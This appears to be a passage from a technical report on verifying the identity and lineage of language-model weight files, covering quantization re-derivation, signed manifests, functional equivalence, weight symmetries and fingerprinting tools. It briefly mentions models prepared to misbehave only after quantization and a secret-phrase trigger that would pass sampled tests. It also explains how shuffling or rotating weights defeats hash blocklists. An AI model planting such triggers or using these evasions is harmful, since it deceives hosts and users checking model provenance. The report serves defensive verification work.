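Even a perfect match does not show that the source weights W are good. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on GGUF quantization that uses models prepared to misbehave only after quantization, and re-derivation would reproduce such a quantized file exactly.

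### What signing and attestation schemes record

Liu and Tsai checked whether existing schemes for documenting models record the information needed to re-derive a file. An OpenSSF signature, which Sigstore's software can produce, covers the importance matrix if the signer releases it with the other files, but the scheme doesn't link the matrix to the quantized file that depends on it. CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components, has a machine-learning version that lists models and datasets.

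A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, goes furthest. Version 01, from August 2026, records hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program, along with an allowed error for each layer. It is one person's proposal and hasn't been adopted. The program's hash shows whether two people have the same quantizer, but someone with a different type of processor can't run that program and can't tell from the hash how to build an equivalent one. The error limits have the same weakness as any distance threshold. None of the three schemes requires users to list the importance matrix as an input or describe the build.

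Liu and Tsai propose that the person who quantizes a model should sign a manifest containing the hash of W, the recipe, the importance matrix, the other components and the environment. Independent parties would repeat the quantization and publish whether the result matched, in a public log from which nobody can delete entries. Ordinary users would only have to read the log. Most of the technology exists, and ggufpacker already publishes such results for the files it packages. It can't do so for most k-quants made without the compiler setting, although its Q8_0 files are exact.

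Checking only a random part of each file would be cheaper. If the file has N superblocks and someone has tampered with m of them, a checker who repeats the quantization for k random superblocks finds at least one altered superblock with probability

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the approximation holds when k and m are both small compared with N. A 95% chance requires k to be about 3N/m. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million superblocks, so finding 100 altered ones takes about 810,000 checks. If only one is altered, the checker has to cover 95% of the file. There is also little saving in downloads, because an ordinary hash of W can confirm the original weights for those superblocks only if the checker has all 14 gigabytes.

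A manifest can also be valid but incomplete. Miao, Dai and Li (2026), in *H-CRSPV*, built 36 test releases in which every signature and proof was correct but the evidence didn't cover everything the declared procedure required. For a quantized release, the missing piece could be one tensor. A checker that verified only what it received accepted all 36. Their own system, which fixes the list of requirements before the publisher chooses any evidence, rejected all 36 and accepted six complete releases. Three other methods that compared the evidence with a full list also rejected all 36, so the list seems to matter more than the rest of the system. Full re-derivation avoids this problem because the checker remakes every tensor.

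### Which copies it can recognise

Re-derivation can confirm any of the ten altered copies if its maker discloses enough. For a comparison of tensor hashes, the requirements are roughly these:

| Copy | What the maker has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Re-saved, resharded, PyTorch checkpoint | nothing beyond the source |
| Cast to FP32 or FP16 | the number format |
| FP16 GGUF | the converter's version and options |
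| 4-bit | the recipe, any importance matrix, the quantizer's version and build |
| Noisy | the random numbers, or the program and starting value that generated them |
| Reordered | the new order of the hidden units |
| Merged | the other model and the proportions |
| Fine-tuned | the training text and its order, all settings, and probably the hardware |

Whether the last four count as "the same model" depends on which procedures people have agreed to accept. Unlike a distance threshold, the method separates a fine-tuned copy from a quantized one, however close their weights are. It also links the two 4-bit copies even if their hashes differ, since both come from the same W.

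This check takes more work than comparing file hashes. The checker has to download the source as well as the copy, install the right version of the quantizer and run it, though llama.cpp's quantizer needs no graphics card. GPTQ and AWQ usually run on graphics cards, and Liu and Tsai expect that some of these methods won't give exactly repeatable results. A processor with a protected area could instead sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, but users would then have to trust the hardware.

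Someone who wants to hide where a model came from will withhold the inputs or give false ones. The re-derived file then doesn't match, but a mismatch could equally mean a wrong guess about the compiler. This seriously limits the method for a host that wants to block a model, since uploaders have no reason to cooperate.

The host can still do some of the work in advance by quantizing the model in common ways and adding the hashes to its list. Suppose it covers 23 presets, ten versions of the quantizer that give different results, builds with and without fused multiply-add, and three choices of importance matrix (none, or one of two that popular publishers have released). That makes 1,380 quantizations for each blocked model. Their hashes would take up only 44 kilobytes, so the main burden is the computing needed to make the files.

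Storing a hash for each tensor in each format works better than storing one for each complete file. llama.cpp quantizes every tensor separately, so the host would recognise the tensors in any mix of known formats, even a new one. For 300 tensors, 24 formats and the same versions, builds and matrices, the list has 432,000 entries and takes about 14 megabytes. The normalization weights stay in FP32 and would match without this work, but they may well be the same in a fine-tuned copy, so they may not distinguish it from the original.

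The host also has to keep updating the list. The release notes of localLLM, an R package for running language models, report about 3,100 changes to llama.cpp between April and October 2026, including a new quantization format, Q2_0. Few of these changes will have affected the quantizer's output, but the host has to find out which ones did. If an uploader computes an importance matrix from their own text, the resulting k-quant tensors are also very unlikely to be on any list.

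## Identical behaviour from different weights

An uploader can get past a list of tensor hashes without a new importance matrix by shuffling the model's hidden units, as in the reordered copy. None of the methods described so far can match that copy to the release unless its maker discloses the new order. But people who use a model see only its outputs, which the shuffling hardly changes, so "the same model" could mean one that gives the same outputs.

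Two sets of weights are functionally equivalent if the networks that use them produce the same output for every input. For a language model, the input is a text, and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

Approximate equivalence depends on the choice of a set of inputs, a measure D of the difference between two outputs, and a tolerance ε. Models A and B are approximately equivalent if the average of D(f_A(x), f_B(x)) over those inputs is at most ε. A stricter version uses the largest difference instead of the average. Two people who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models without either making a mistake.

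### Swapping and scaling hidden units

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows how different weights can give the same function. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

| Network | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output | Output for x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | 3h₁ + 0.5h₂ | 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 9.5 |
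| Swapped | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.5h₁ + 3h₂ | 0.5 × 7 + 3 × 2 = 9.5 |
| Scaled | ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | 1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ | 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 9.5 |

The outputs agree for every input. Swapping the units only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Scaling preserves the output because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c, so doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight cancel out.

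Each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has a feed-forward part that works in a similar way. If it has m hidden units, they can be ordered in m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 ways. A model with 7 billion weights might have around 10,000 hidden units per layer, and 10,000! has 35,660 digits. An uploader can shuffle each layer separately, so with 32 layers the number of possible versions has over a million digits, which is too many for a host to list all their hashes.

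Scaling is more limited in many language models. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function, and multiplies the result by the other. Scaling the sum that goes through the smooth function would change the output. But scaling the other sum by any nonzero factor, even a negative one, leaves the output unchanged if the outgoing weights are divided by the same factor.

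### Rotating what the model computes

Attention, the part of a transformer that uses the query and key matrices, scores a query against a key by multiplying them number by number and adding the products. For the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 4), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−4, 3), and the score is still (−1) × (−4) + 2 × 3 = 10.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, give the general rule. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the queries and keys, anyone can pick an invertible matrix C and replace W_Q with W_Q C and W_K with W_K C^(−T), where C^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of C. The scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, which doesn't change:

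(W_Q C)(W_K C^(−T))^T = W_Q C C^(−1) W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T.

Their equations don't include the rotations that Llama-type models apply to queries and keys to encode word positions. In those models, applying C before the position rotation must give the same result as applying it after, which mostly restricts C to rotating and scaling each pair of numbers separately. The two matrices that carry a word's content through the attention step have no position rotation between them, so any invertible matrix works there.

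Someone can also rotate the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next and adjust every matrix that reads or writes it to compensate. Llama-type models normalize this list by its vector length, which a rotation doesn't change, but the normalization weights must first be merged into the matrices that follow them. A rotated copy contains new numbers throughout, whereas a reordered copy contains the release's numbers in new places.

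Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990) analysed such symmetries in *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces*. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked whether ReLU networks have any symmetries besides swapping and scaling. For networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, they constructed weights for which these two are the only changes that preserve the function. This isn't true of all weights. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, for example, its incoming weights can be anything. The result doesn't cover transformers, since their feed-forward layers widen before they narrow and attention has symmetries of its own.

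### Differences in the last digits

Mathematically equivalent weights can produce different outputs on a computer. The reordered copy adds the same products in a different order, and rounding after each addition can change the total. Rotating the weights also requires rounding the new values to BF16, which can change each one by up to 0.4%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that an unchanged model's responses can depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the computer handles in the same batch. This happens even if the program always picks the most likely token, because a tiny rounding difference can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. The rest of the text then continues from a different token.

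In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) generated 225 answers on one computer and repeated them on another with the same type of graphics card and the same software. Every answer matched byte for byte. But when Patodiya ran five model files on both NVIDIA and Apple hardware, each file produced different text on the two. A hash of a model's answers to a fixed list of prompts would therefore differ between the two kinds of hardware, even for the same file.

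### Canonical forms

If many sets of weights give the same function, one could try to pick a standard version of each function's weights, called a canonical form, and hash that. For the small ReLU network, the rule could scale each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, then sort the units by the size of their outgoing weights. The incoming weights (1, −1) have length √2, so that unit's outgoing weight of 3 becomes 4.243. The other unit's outgoing weight becomes 0.5 × √5, or 1.118. All three networks in the table end up with the same weights in the same order.

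The rule has to break ties between units of equal size. If the units were only shuffled, an exact solution is to join all of each hidden unit's stored weights, incoming and outgoing, into one string of bytes and sort the units by these strings. Only identical units can then tie, and their order doesn't matter. Adding this step to the canonical tensor hash would make it match the reordered copy, provided the maker shuffled only the feed-forward units.

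Noise in the weights changes the hash, and it also changes the order that sorting by row length produces. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, each with a row of 4,096 incoming weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The row lengths will all be close to 1.28, and neighbours in the sorted list will typically differ by about 0.0000035. Changing each weight by about one BF16 step changes a row's length by about 0.0001, nearly 30 times that gap, so almost every unit moves to a new position. If the lengths varied ten times as much, as they might in a real model, the noise would still be about three times the gap.

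Sorting would therefore make the noisy copy look as far from the release as an unrelated model, although its weights were only 0.005σ away before. Someone with both models can avoid this by pairing each unit with its most similar counterpart. Other methods use measurements that don't depend on the order of the units, such as the fingerprint that Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

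Two models with the same canonical form compute the same function. Models with different canonical forms may also compute the same function, because they may differ by a symmetry that the canonicalization rule doesn't cover.

### How close is a quantized model?

A quantized model doesn't compute the same function as the original, so "functionally identical" can only mean approximately equivalent. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of approximate equivalence. A quantized model is task-lossless if its scores on standard tests match the original's to within the variation caused by random sampling, and distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities are practically the same as the original's.

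The overlap between two models' next-token probabilities measures how closely they agree. Suppose the release gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the quantized copy gives 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08. Adding the smaller number for each token gives 0.65 + 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.93. If both models draw tokens at random, with the draws coordinated to match as often as possible, they pick the same token 93% of the time. Another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up p × log(p/q) over the tokens, where p is the release's probability and q is the quantized copy's. Here it is about 0.014, which is harder to interpret.

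Helcig and colleagues call a model distribution-lossless if the overlap averages about 0.99. The next table shows some of their results for Llama models. SLQ is their own quantization method, which gives some layers more bits than others. QTIP and YAQA are other groups' methods.

| Model | Method and bits per weight | Average test score, relative to the original | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
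| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP, 3 | 96.0% | 0.917 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QTIP, 4 | 97.9% | 0.952 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | YAQA, 4 | 99.5% | 0.962 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | QTIP, 4 | 99.9% | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SLQ, 6.55 | 99.9% | at least 0.985 (target) |

The last two rows have the same average score, but the 4-bit model's probabilities are noticeably further from the original's. These differences build up over a long answer. If each token matched independently, two 100-token answers would be identical less than 1% of the time with an overlap of 0.954, compared with 37% of the time with an overlap of 0.99.

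Even the more faithful versions don't behave identically to the original. When Helcig and colleagues fed 6,531 tokens written by Qwen3-8B through a 5.7-bit copy of it, the copy's top choice differed for 1.9% of them. The differences they found were only in style, such as synonyms and punctuation. Copies at about 4.7 and 4.2 bits used 2 to 3% more tokens to reason through maths problems, so a user could pay more for the same score.

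### Equal scores, different answers

A test score can stay the same while many individual answers change, because new mistakes and new correct answers cancel out. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this using published results for individual questions in 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median accuracy change was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 12%.

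In 145 of the comparisons, both models had exactly the same accuracy, yet in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, the original and quantized models each got 34 questions right that the other got wrong. These counts leave out questions where both models gave wrong answers but different ones.

The comparisons came from two sources, which Singh also analysed separately:

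| | Community versions of 2023-era models | Red Hat's versions of Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median share of questions that changed | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |

The newer versions are much closer to their originals, but about five times as many answers still change as you would expect from the accuracy figure. Quantization doesn't cause all of these changes. Kübler and colleagues found that answers also often flip between right and wrong when the model is unaltered, because of the rounding differences described above. Published results also don't come from a random sample of all quantized models.

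Two quantized copies of the same model can also give different answers. Singh quantized Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with GPTQ and with AWQ, using the same sample text for both, and gave each copy 1,000 maths problems. Averaged over five sample texts, only the GPTQ copy was correct on 9.1% of the problems, and only the AWQ copy was correct on 8.5%. In five of eight combinations of model and test, changing the sample text reversed which method scored higher.

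Answers seem to change most when the original model is unsure of them. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 sets of questions about social bias. Up to 21% of responses on a set changed between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall bias score. On multiple-choice questions, 10 to 20% of the uncertain responses changed, but on most sets fewer than 2% of the confident ones did. 4-bit versions had four to six times as many changes as 8-bit versions. Within one model, bias got worse by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others.

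*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports something similar for reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. Among 1,353 comparisons that had been close, rounding one such model to 4 bits reversed 13.2% of its correct choices and 23.8% of its wrong ones. Most of the choices had been correct, so more got worse (126) than got better (94).

Quantizing to eight bits is usually safer, but not always. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), an 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B was nearly as accurate as the original (42.87% against 43.31%) but gave biased responses 15.1 percentage points less often. This may not be an improvement, because a model can also avoid biased responses by declining to answer more questions. These studies measured social bias, so a researcher who wants to know whether a quantized copy still refuses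 to help with dangerous tasks would have to test that separately. Attackers can also prepare a model to behave differently once somebody quantizes it.

### Below four bits

At two or three bits, small models can lose abilities in ways that are easy to overlook. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 sets of GGUF files on 429 rare English words. They asked each model to use each word in a sentence and, separately, to define it. With Q4_K_M, models with at least 1 billion weights did about as well as the originals. With Q2_K, the smallest format, some files were unusable, and working models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost 20 to 67% of the definitions they had got right before, though they could usually still write sentences with the words. At full precision, one model defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Its Q2_K version failed to define the word but still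 used it in a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe".

Perplexity didn't show how much each file had lost. Two Q2_K files had perplexities 44.7% and 47.6% above their originals, but one lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other 43.6%. Singh and colleagues also found that files of the same model from two publishers, Ollama and Unsloth, gave different results.

Patodiya tested 327 GGUF files to find any that had stopped working altogether. Of these, 305 came from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and 22 came from Hugging Face. Patodiya gave each model 15 easy programming tasks, then gave a full set of 164 to those that failed nearly all of them. Seven of the official files solved at most six of the 164, although more precise versions of the same models worked.

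The files weren't damaged. Patodiya quantized the original weights again without an importance matrix, and all five of the files tested this way matched tensor for tensor. Re-derivation would therefore have confirmed them as correct copies. (The first version of the study had called them defective, because it compared them with files from a publisher who did use an importance matrix.) Four of the five were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B:

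| Format | Tasks solved by Ollama's file | Tasks solved with an importance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 of 164 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 of 164 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 of 164 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 of 164 | 80–86 |
| 4-bit | 132 of 164 | not tested |

Supplying an importance matrix also makes llama.cpp search for scales differently, so the gain may not come from the sample text alone. The same formats without an importance matrix worked for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the recipe. The failure was also easy to miss. When asked for a function that returns the length of a text, the Q3_K_M file produced a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no code to compute the length.

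The same weights can also behave differently with different settings. Two files of another model lacked a chat template, which defines how a program marks the user's and the model's turns. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks with a generic template, and 98 and 101 with the model's own template. A claim about a model's behaviour therefore has to specify the template and other settings as well as the weights.

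### What a test can establish

Suppose the release and a copy answer the same 1,000 questions. Only the release is right on 60 of them, and only the copy is right on 40. Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only these 100 questions. If neither model were better, each model would be equally likely to be the one that got a given question right, and the chance of the release getting 60 or more of the 100 right would be 2.8%. This is fairly good evidence that the copy is worse. With enough questions, the method can detect small changes. In one of their experiments, a drop of 0.79 percentage points would have occurred by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

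With 52 questions one way and 48 the other, the test finds no significant difference. This doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a short test can miss a real difference. Showing equivalence requires choosing a margin in advance, for example 2 percentage points, and checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. Here the interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.04 points, so the copy narrowly fails this check and the result is inconclusive.

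Singh gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing if the two accuracies are in fact equal:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × p) / m²,

where p is the share of questions that change between right and wrong, and m is the margin. For p = 12% and a margin of 2 points, n is 1,855. A margin of 0.1 points requires about 742,000. At a margin of 2 points, 4.9% of the comparisons with older models and 17.2% of those with newer ones were equivalent. Most of the rest, 69% and 78% of the totals, were inconclusive.

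Passing this test shows only that the average accuracies are close, and 12% of the individual results may still have changed. Other tests compare the outputs themselves, which is useful when someone can reach a model only over the internet. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a test that collects answers from both models to the same prompts and measures how similar the texts are, for example by counting the positions where their characters match. If the models are the same, two answers from different sets should on average be as similar as two from the same set. The test rejects that assumption if answers from different sets are clearly less alike.

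A second approach, which *DiFR* (2025) attributes to Zhu and colleagues, uses a trusted copy of the model on the checker's own computer. For each prompt, the checker gets one answer from the remote model and about 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the remote answer among them by the probability the trusted copy gives each answer. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so if the remote answers rank low too often, the remote model is probably different.

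No finite number of prompts can prove exact equivalence. If two models give the same output as each other on each of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind would give different outputs. That confidence doesn't extend to other kinds of prompts. A copy that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret phrase would almost certainly pass the test.

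### Close enough to what?

Unlike exact functional equivalence, approximate equivalence isn't transitive, for the same reason that closeness of weights isn't. Suppose a host accepts a copy if at most 5% of its answers differ. Someone copies a released model and changes answers 1 to 4 on a list of 100, then someone else copies that copy and changes answers 5 to 8. Each copy is close enough to the model it came from, but the second differs from the release on 8% of the answers. After 25 such steps, all 100 answers could be different.

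The host can stop this drift by comparing every copy with the release. Two accepted copies may still differ from each other on up to 10% of the answers, as the two 4-bit copies might. So the host can say which copies behave like the release, but it can't sort all models into groups that behave alike and give each group an identifier.

With the release as the reference, the altered copies would probably compare as follows:

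| Copy | Behaviour compared with the release |
|---|---|
| Re-saved, resharded, PyTorch checkpoint | the same if run in the same way |
| Cast to FP32 | the same function, with possible differences in the last digits |
| Cast to FP16, FP16 GGUF | nearly the same, since only the tiniest weights change |
| Reordered | the same function, with possible differences in the last digits |
| Noisy | very close |
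| 4-bit | similar average scores, but often several percent of individual results change |
| Fine-tuned | different on medical questions, perhaps similar elsewhere |
| Merged | depends on the other model |

Merging a model with a close relative can work well, but merging it with an independently trained model would probably ruin both, because their hidden units are in unrelated orders and averaging their weights would mix units that do different things.

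These comparisons take more computation than reading a file, because the checker has to run the model. Patodiya's 15 tasks took about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card. That many tasks is enough to find a broken file but far too few to show equivalence within 2 points.

A release can behave differently after somebody moves it from an NVIDIA card to an Apple computer, so anyone who wants to call it the same model has to accept some tolerance. Neither the weights nor the outputs determine how large that tolerance should be. One can object that an unchanged average doesn't help a user whose answer changed, and that any copy which behaves differently is therefore a different model. But that rule would also make the release itself a different model after the move.

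How much a copy's behaviour may differ from the original's depends on the purpose. A programmer choosing a smaller copy might accept a loss of 2 points on programming tasks. A researcher who has shown that the original release can't do something dangerous needs to know that the copy isn't more capable at that task, but wouldn't mind if it were worse. Someone trying to reproduce a published conversation word for word can accept no difference, and also needs the same hardware and software.

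This answer works only if people choose the tolerance before they see the results, since otherwise they can pick one that the copy already meets. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a tolerance in advance. A host that wants to keep out every version of a model can't set a suitable tolerance, because an uploader can change the model's behaviour as much as they like by training it further.

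## Common origin, measured from weights and outputs

Further training can change a model's behaviour, but unless the training is very long, most weights stay close to their released values. A host that wants to find every version of a model can therefore check where a file's weights came from, even if the model no longer behaves like the release.

Model B descends from model A if someone computed B's weights starting from A's, in one or more steps. B's lineage is the record of those steps. Two models have a common origin if one descends from the other or both descend from a third.

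All ten altered copies descend from the release, but they aren't all the same model. The fine-tuned copy answers medical questions differently, so it shares the release's origin but not its function. The merged copy descends from two models. If someone merges model A with an unrelated model B, the result shares an origin with each, but A and B still have no common origin. Common origin therefore can't be used to sort all models into separate families.

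Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights doesn't descend from its teacher, even if the two behave alike. Many students start from an existing model instead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained Qwen and Llama models to imitate its own R1 model, so the resulting R1 distillations descend from Qwen or Llama, not from R1.

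Uploaders to Hugging Face can name a model's parent in the `base_model` metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of the models on the site declare no parent, according to a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that Adil and Aamir cite. A later count by Lan and colleagues similarly found usable information in about a quarter of repositories. Anyone who needs to know the lineage of the other models has to measure it.

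### Hashes that tolerate small changes

Websites that look for copies of known images have a similar problem, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its file hash. They can use a perceptual hash instead. A simple one shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and writes a 1 for each square lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 bits. Recompression changes few of these bits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half. The website counts the bits that differ (the Hamming distance) and reports a match if the count is low enough. Because the two hashes don't have to be equal, the proof that no exact hash can ignore noise doesn't apply.

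Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, do something similar for image-recognition networks. They keep the largest sixteenth of a network's weights, cut them into segments, and measure how lopsided and heavy-tailed the values in each segment are. They also include the number of layers and each layer's share of the weights, then round all these values to form a 484-bit hash.

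The method classifies two networks as related if their hashes differ by less than 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hashes of eight unrelated networks differed by between 0.35 and 0.51. Fine-tuned and distilled versions stayed below 0.32, and so did versions with less than 70% of their weights set to zero.

But the eight networks all had different architectures, and the architecture is part of the hash. Yang and Chen didn't compare independently trained networks with the same architecture, which are the most likely to match by mistake. The distilled students had the same architecture as their teachers, so some of the similarity may come from the shared architecture.

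### Cosine similarity

Most fingerprints for language models are lists of numbers, and the usual way to compare two lists u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (√(u₁² + … + uₙ²) × √(v₁² + … + vₙ²)).

It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if the products add up to 0. The next table compares the block of four weights from the quantization example with three other blocks.

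| Compared with 0.12, −0.33, 0.07, 0.70 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.10, −0.30, 0.10, 0.70 (the simple 4-bit version) | 0.998 |
| 0.70, 0.12, −0.33, 0.07 (the same weights in another order) | 0.11 |
| 0.25, 0.30, −0.41, 0.12 (unrelated weights) | −0.03 |

With only four weights, an unrelated block could easily have scored 0.5 by chance. The typical chance score for n unrelated weights is about 1/√n, which is about 0.001 for half a million weights.

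For small changes, the cosine is about 1 − d²/2, where d is the root-mean-square distance in units of σ. The distances estimated earlier for the altered copies therefore translate as follows:

| Copy | Cosine similarity with the release |
|---|---|
| Re-saved, resharded, PyTorch checkpoint, cast, FP16 GGUF | 1, apart from rounding |
| Noisy | about 0.99999 |
| 4-bit, using Q4_0 | about 0.997 |
| Fine-tuned | often above 0.99, lower after long training |
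| Merged equally with an unrelated model | about 0.71 |
| Reordered | near 0 in the matrices affected |

Tang and colleagues measured how the score falls with further training by comparing Llama-2-7B with models derived from it. Vicuna, trained on another 370 million tokens, scored 0.999. A Chinese version trained on 13 billion scored 0.93, and Code Llama, trained on 500 billion, scored 0.53. Unrelated models averaged 0.03, so Code Llama's origin was still easy to see.

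Published similarity scores for the same pair of models can differ widely. For WizardMath-7B and Llama-2-7B, Tang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.9996, while Zhang and colleagues give 0.025, a figure they took from an earlier paper. The difference probably comes from how the weights were aligned. If a fine-tuned model has one extra token in its vocabulary and a program joins all the tensors into one long list, every later weight moves to a new position. Tang and colleagues matched corresponding tensors before comparing them.

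### Counting bits

To find related models for their storage system, Wang and colleagues defined the bit distance between two models with n weights each as

D = (H(w₁, w′₁) + … + H(wₙ, w′ₙ)) / n,

where H counts the bits that differ between two corresponding weights. The BF16 patterns 0x3DCD and 0x3DCC differ in one bit. The neighbouring values 0x3DFF and 0x3E00 (0.1245 and 0.125) differ in ten, because the step between them also changes the exponent. Such steps are rare, so they matter little in an average over billions of weights. The number format matters more. The BF16 pattern 0x3DCD and the FP16 pattern 0x2E68 stand for the same weight but differ in seven bits.

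Between models with a common origin, most of the differing bits were at the end of the fraction, and the sign almost never changed. Between unrelated models, the differences were spread almost evenly over the 16 bits of each weight, except for one or two bits in the exponent. When Wang and colleagues linked models that had a small bit distance between them, 311 models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families formed clear clusters.

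With a threshold of 4 bits, the method correctly decided whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models should be 3.5 to 6 bits from their parents, and unrelated models were more than 6 bits apart. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were only about 4 bits apart. Raising the threshold to 6 bits would put those two in the same family, but the 4-bit threshold misses some heavily fine-tuned models.

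### Singular values

Cosine similarity and bit distance both compare weights at the same position, so they fail on reordered matrices. Singular values stay the same when rows or columns are reordered. They measure how much a matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping its rows gives (0, 1) and (3, 0). If each matrix is read row by row as a single list of numbers, the cosine similarity between the two is 0, but the singular values are still 3 and 1.

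Zhang and colleagues apply this to the product of the query and key matrices, which also stays the same when changes to the two matrices cancel out. For each of the first eight layers, they take the 256 largest singular values of this product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of a second product. These 4,096 numbers form the fingerprint, and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints.

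Zhang and colleagues tested public descendants of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B against ten unrelated models. In this test, the descendants were at a distance of less than 21 and the unrelated models at more than 34, so the researchers set the threshold at 24. The DeepSeek distillations were at a distance of less than 5 from the Qwen and Llama models they started from. A version of Llama2-7B that its makers had cut down to 1.3 billion weights was much closer to the threshold, at 23.25.

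### modelDNA

Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 to combine several of these measurements without downloading whole models. For safetensors files, it works as follows:

1. Read the header of each shard, which takes only kilobytes.
2. For each matrix, hash its role and layer number together with a fixed starting value, and use the result to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights.
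3. Request only the bytes of those blocks from Hugging Face.

The sampled positions don't depend on the weights, so they are the same for any two models of the same shape. Each matrix contributes 524,288 weights, about 1 megabyte in BF16. A Llama-type model with 32 layers and seven large matrices per layer would need about 235 megabytes, within the 100 to 300 megabytes that Adil and Aamir report for models with 7 billion weights. The process takes about two minutes.

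GGUF files need an extra step because their quantized weights are packed in blocks and must be reconstructed. To read weight 1,000,000 of a Q4_K tensor, the program fetches the 144-byte superblock that starts 562,464 bytes into the tensor's data, reconstructs all 256 weights, and keeps the ones it needs. It then compares these approximate weights with the originals.

Adil and Aamir tried this on a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has almost no tensor hashes in common with the BF16 original. The tool read 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file. The copy's cosine similarity was 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

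But a high score doesn't show that a file is just a smaller copy. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tuned model, scored 0.9998 against its parent, higher than the 4-bit copy of Mistral scored against the original. modelDNA identified the right parent but wrongly labelled the model a quantized copy. Adil and Aamir say that at 4 bits and below, the tool can't always distinguish rounding from light fine-tuning.

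Besides the cosine, modelDNA compares the spread of the weights in each layer, the small tensors such as normalization weights, and singular values from every fourth layer. A formula combines the four results into a probability. If a result is unavailable, the tool fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence can't raise the score. It reports descent only at a probability of 0.90 or more and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 unresolved. Adil and Aamir chose these thresholds because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

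### How well was it tested?

The benchmark consists of 15 models from six families whose developers had documented the parents. modelDNA compared each with eight possible parents.

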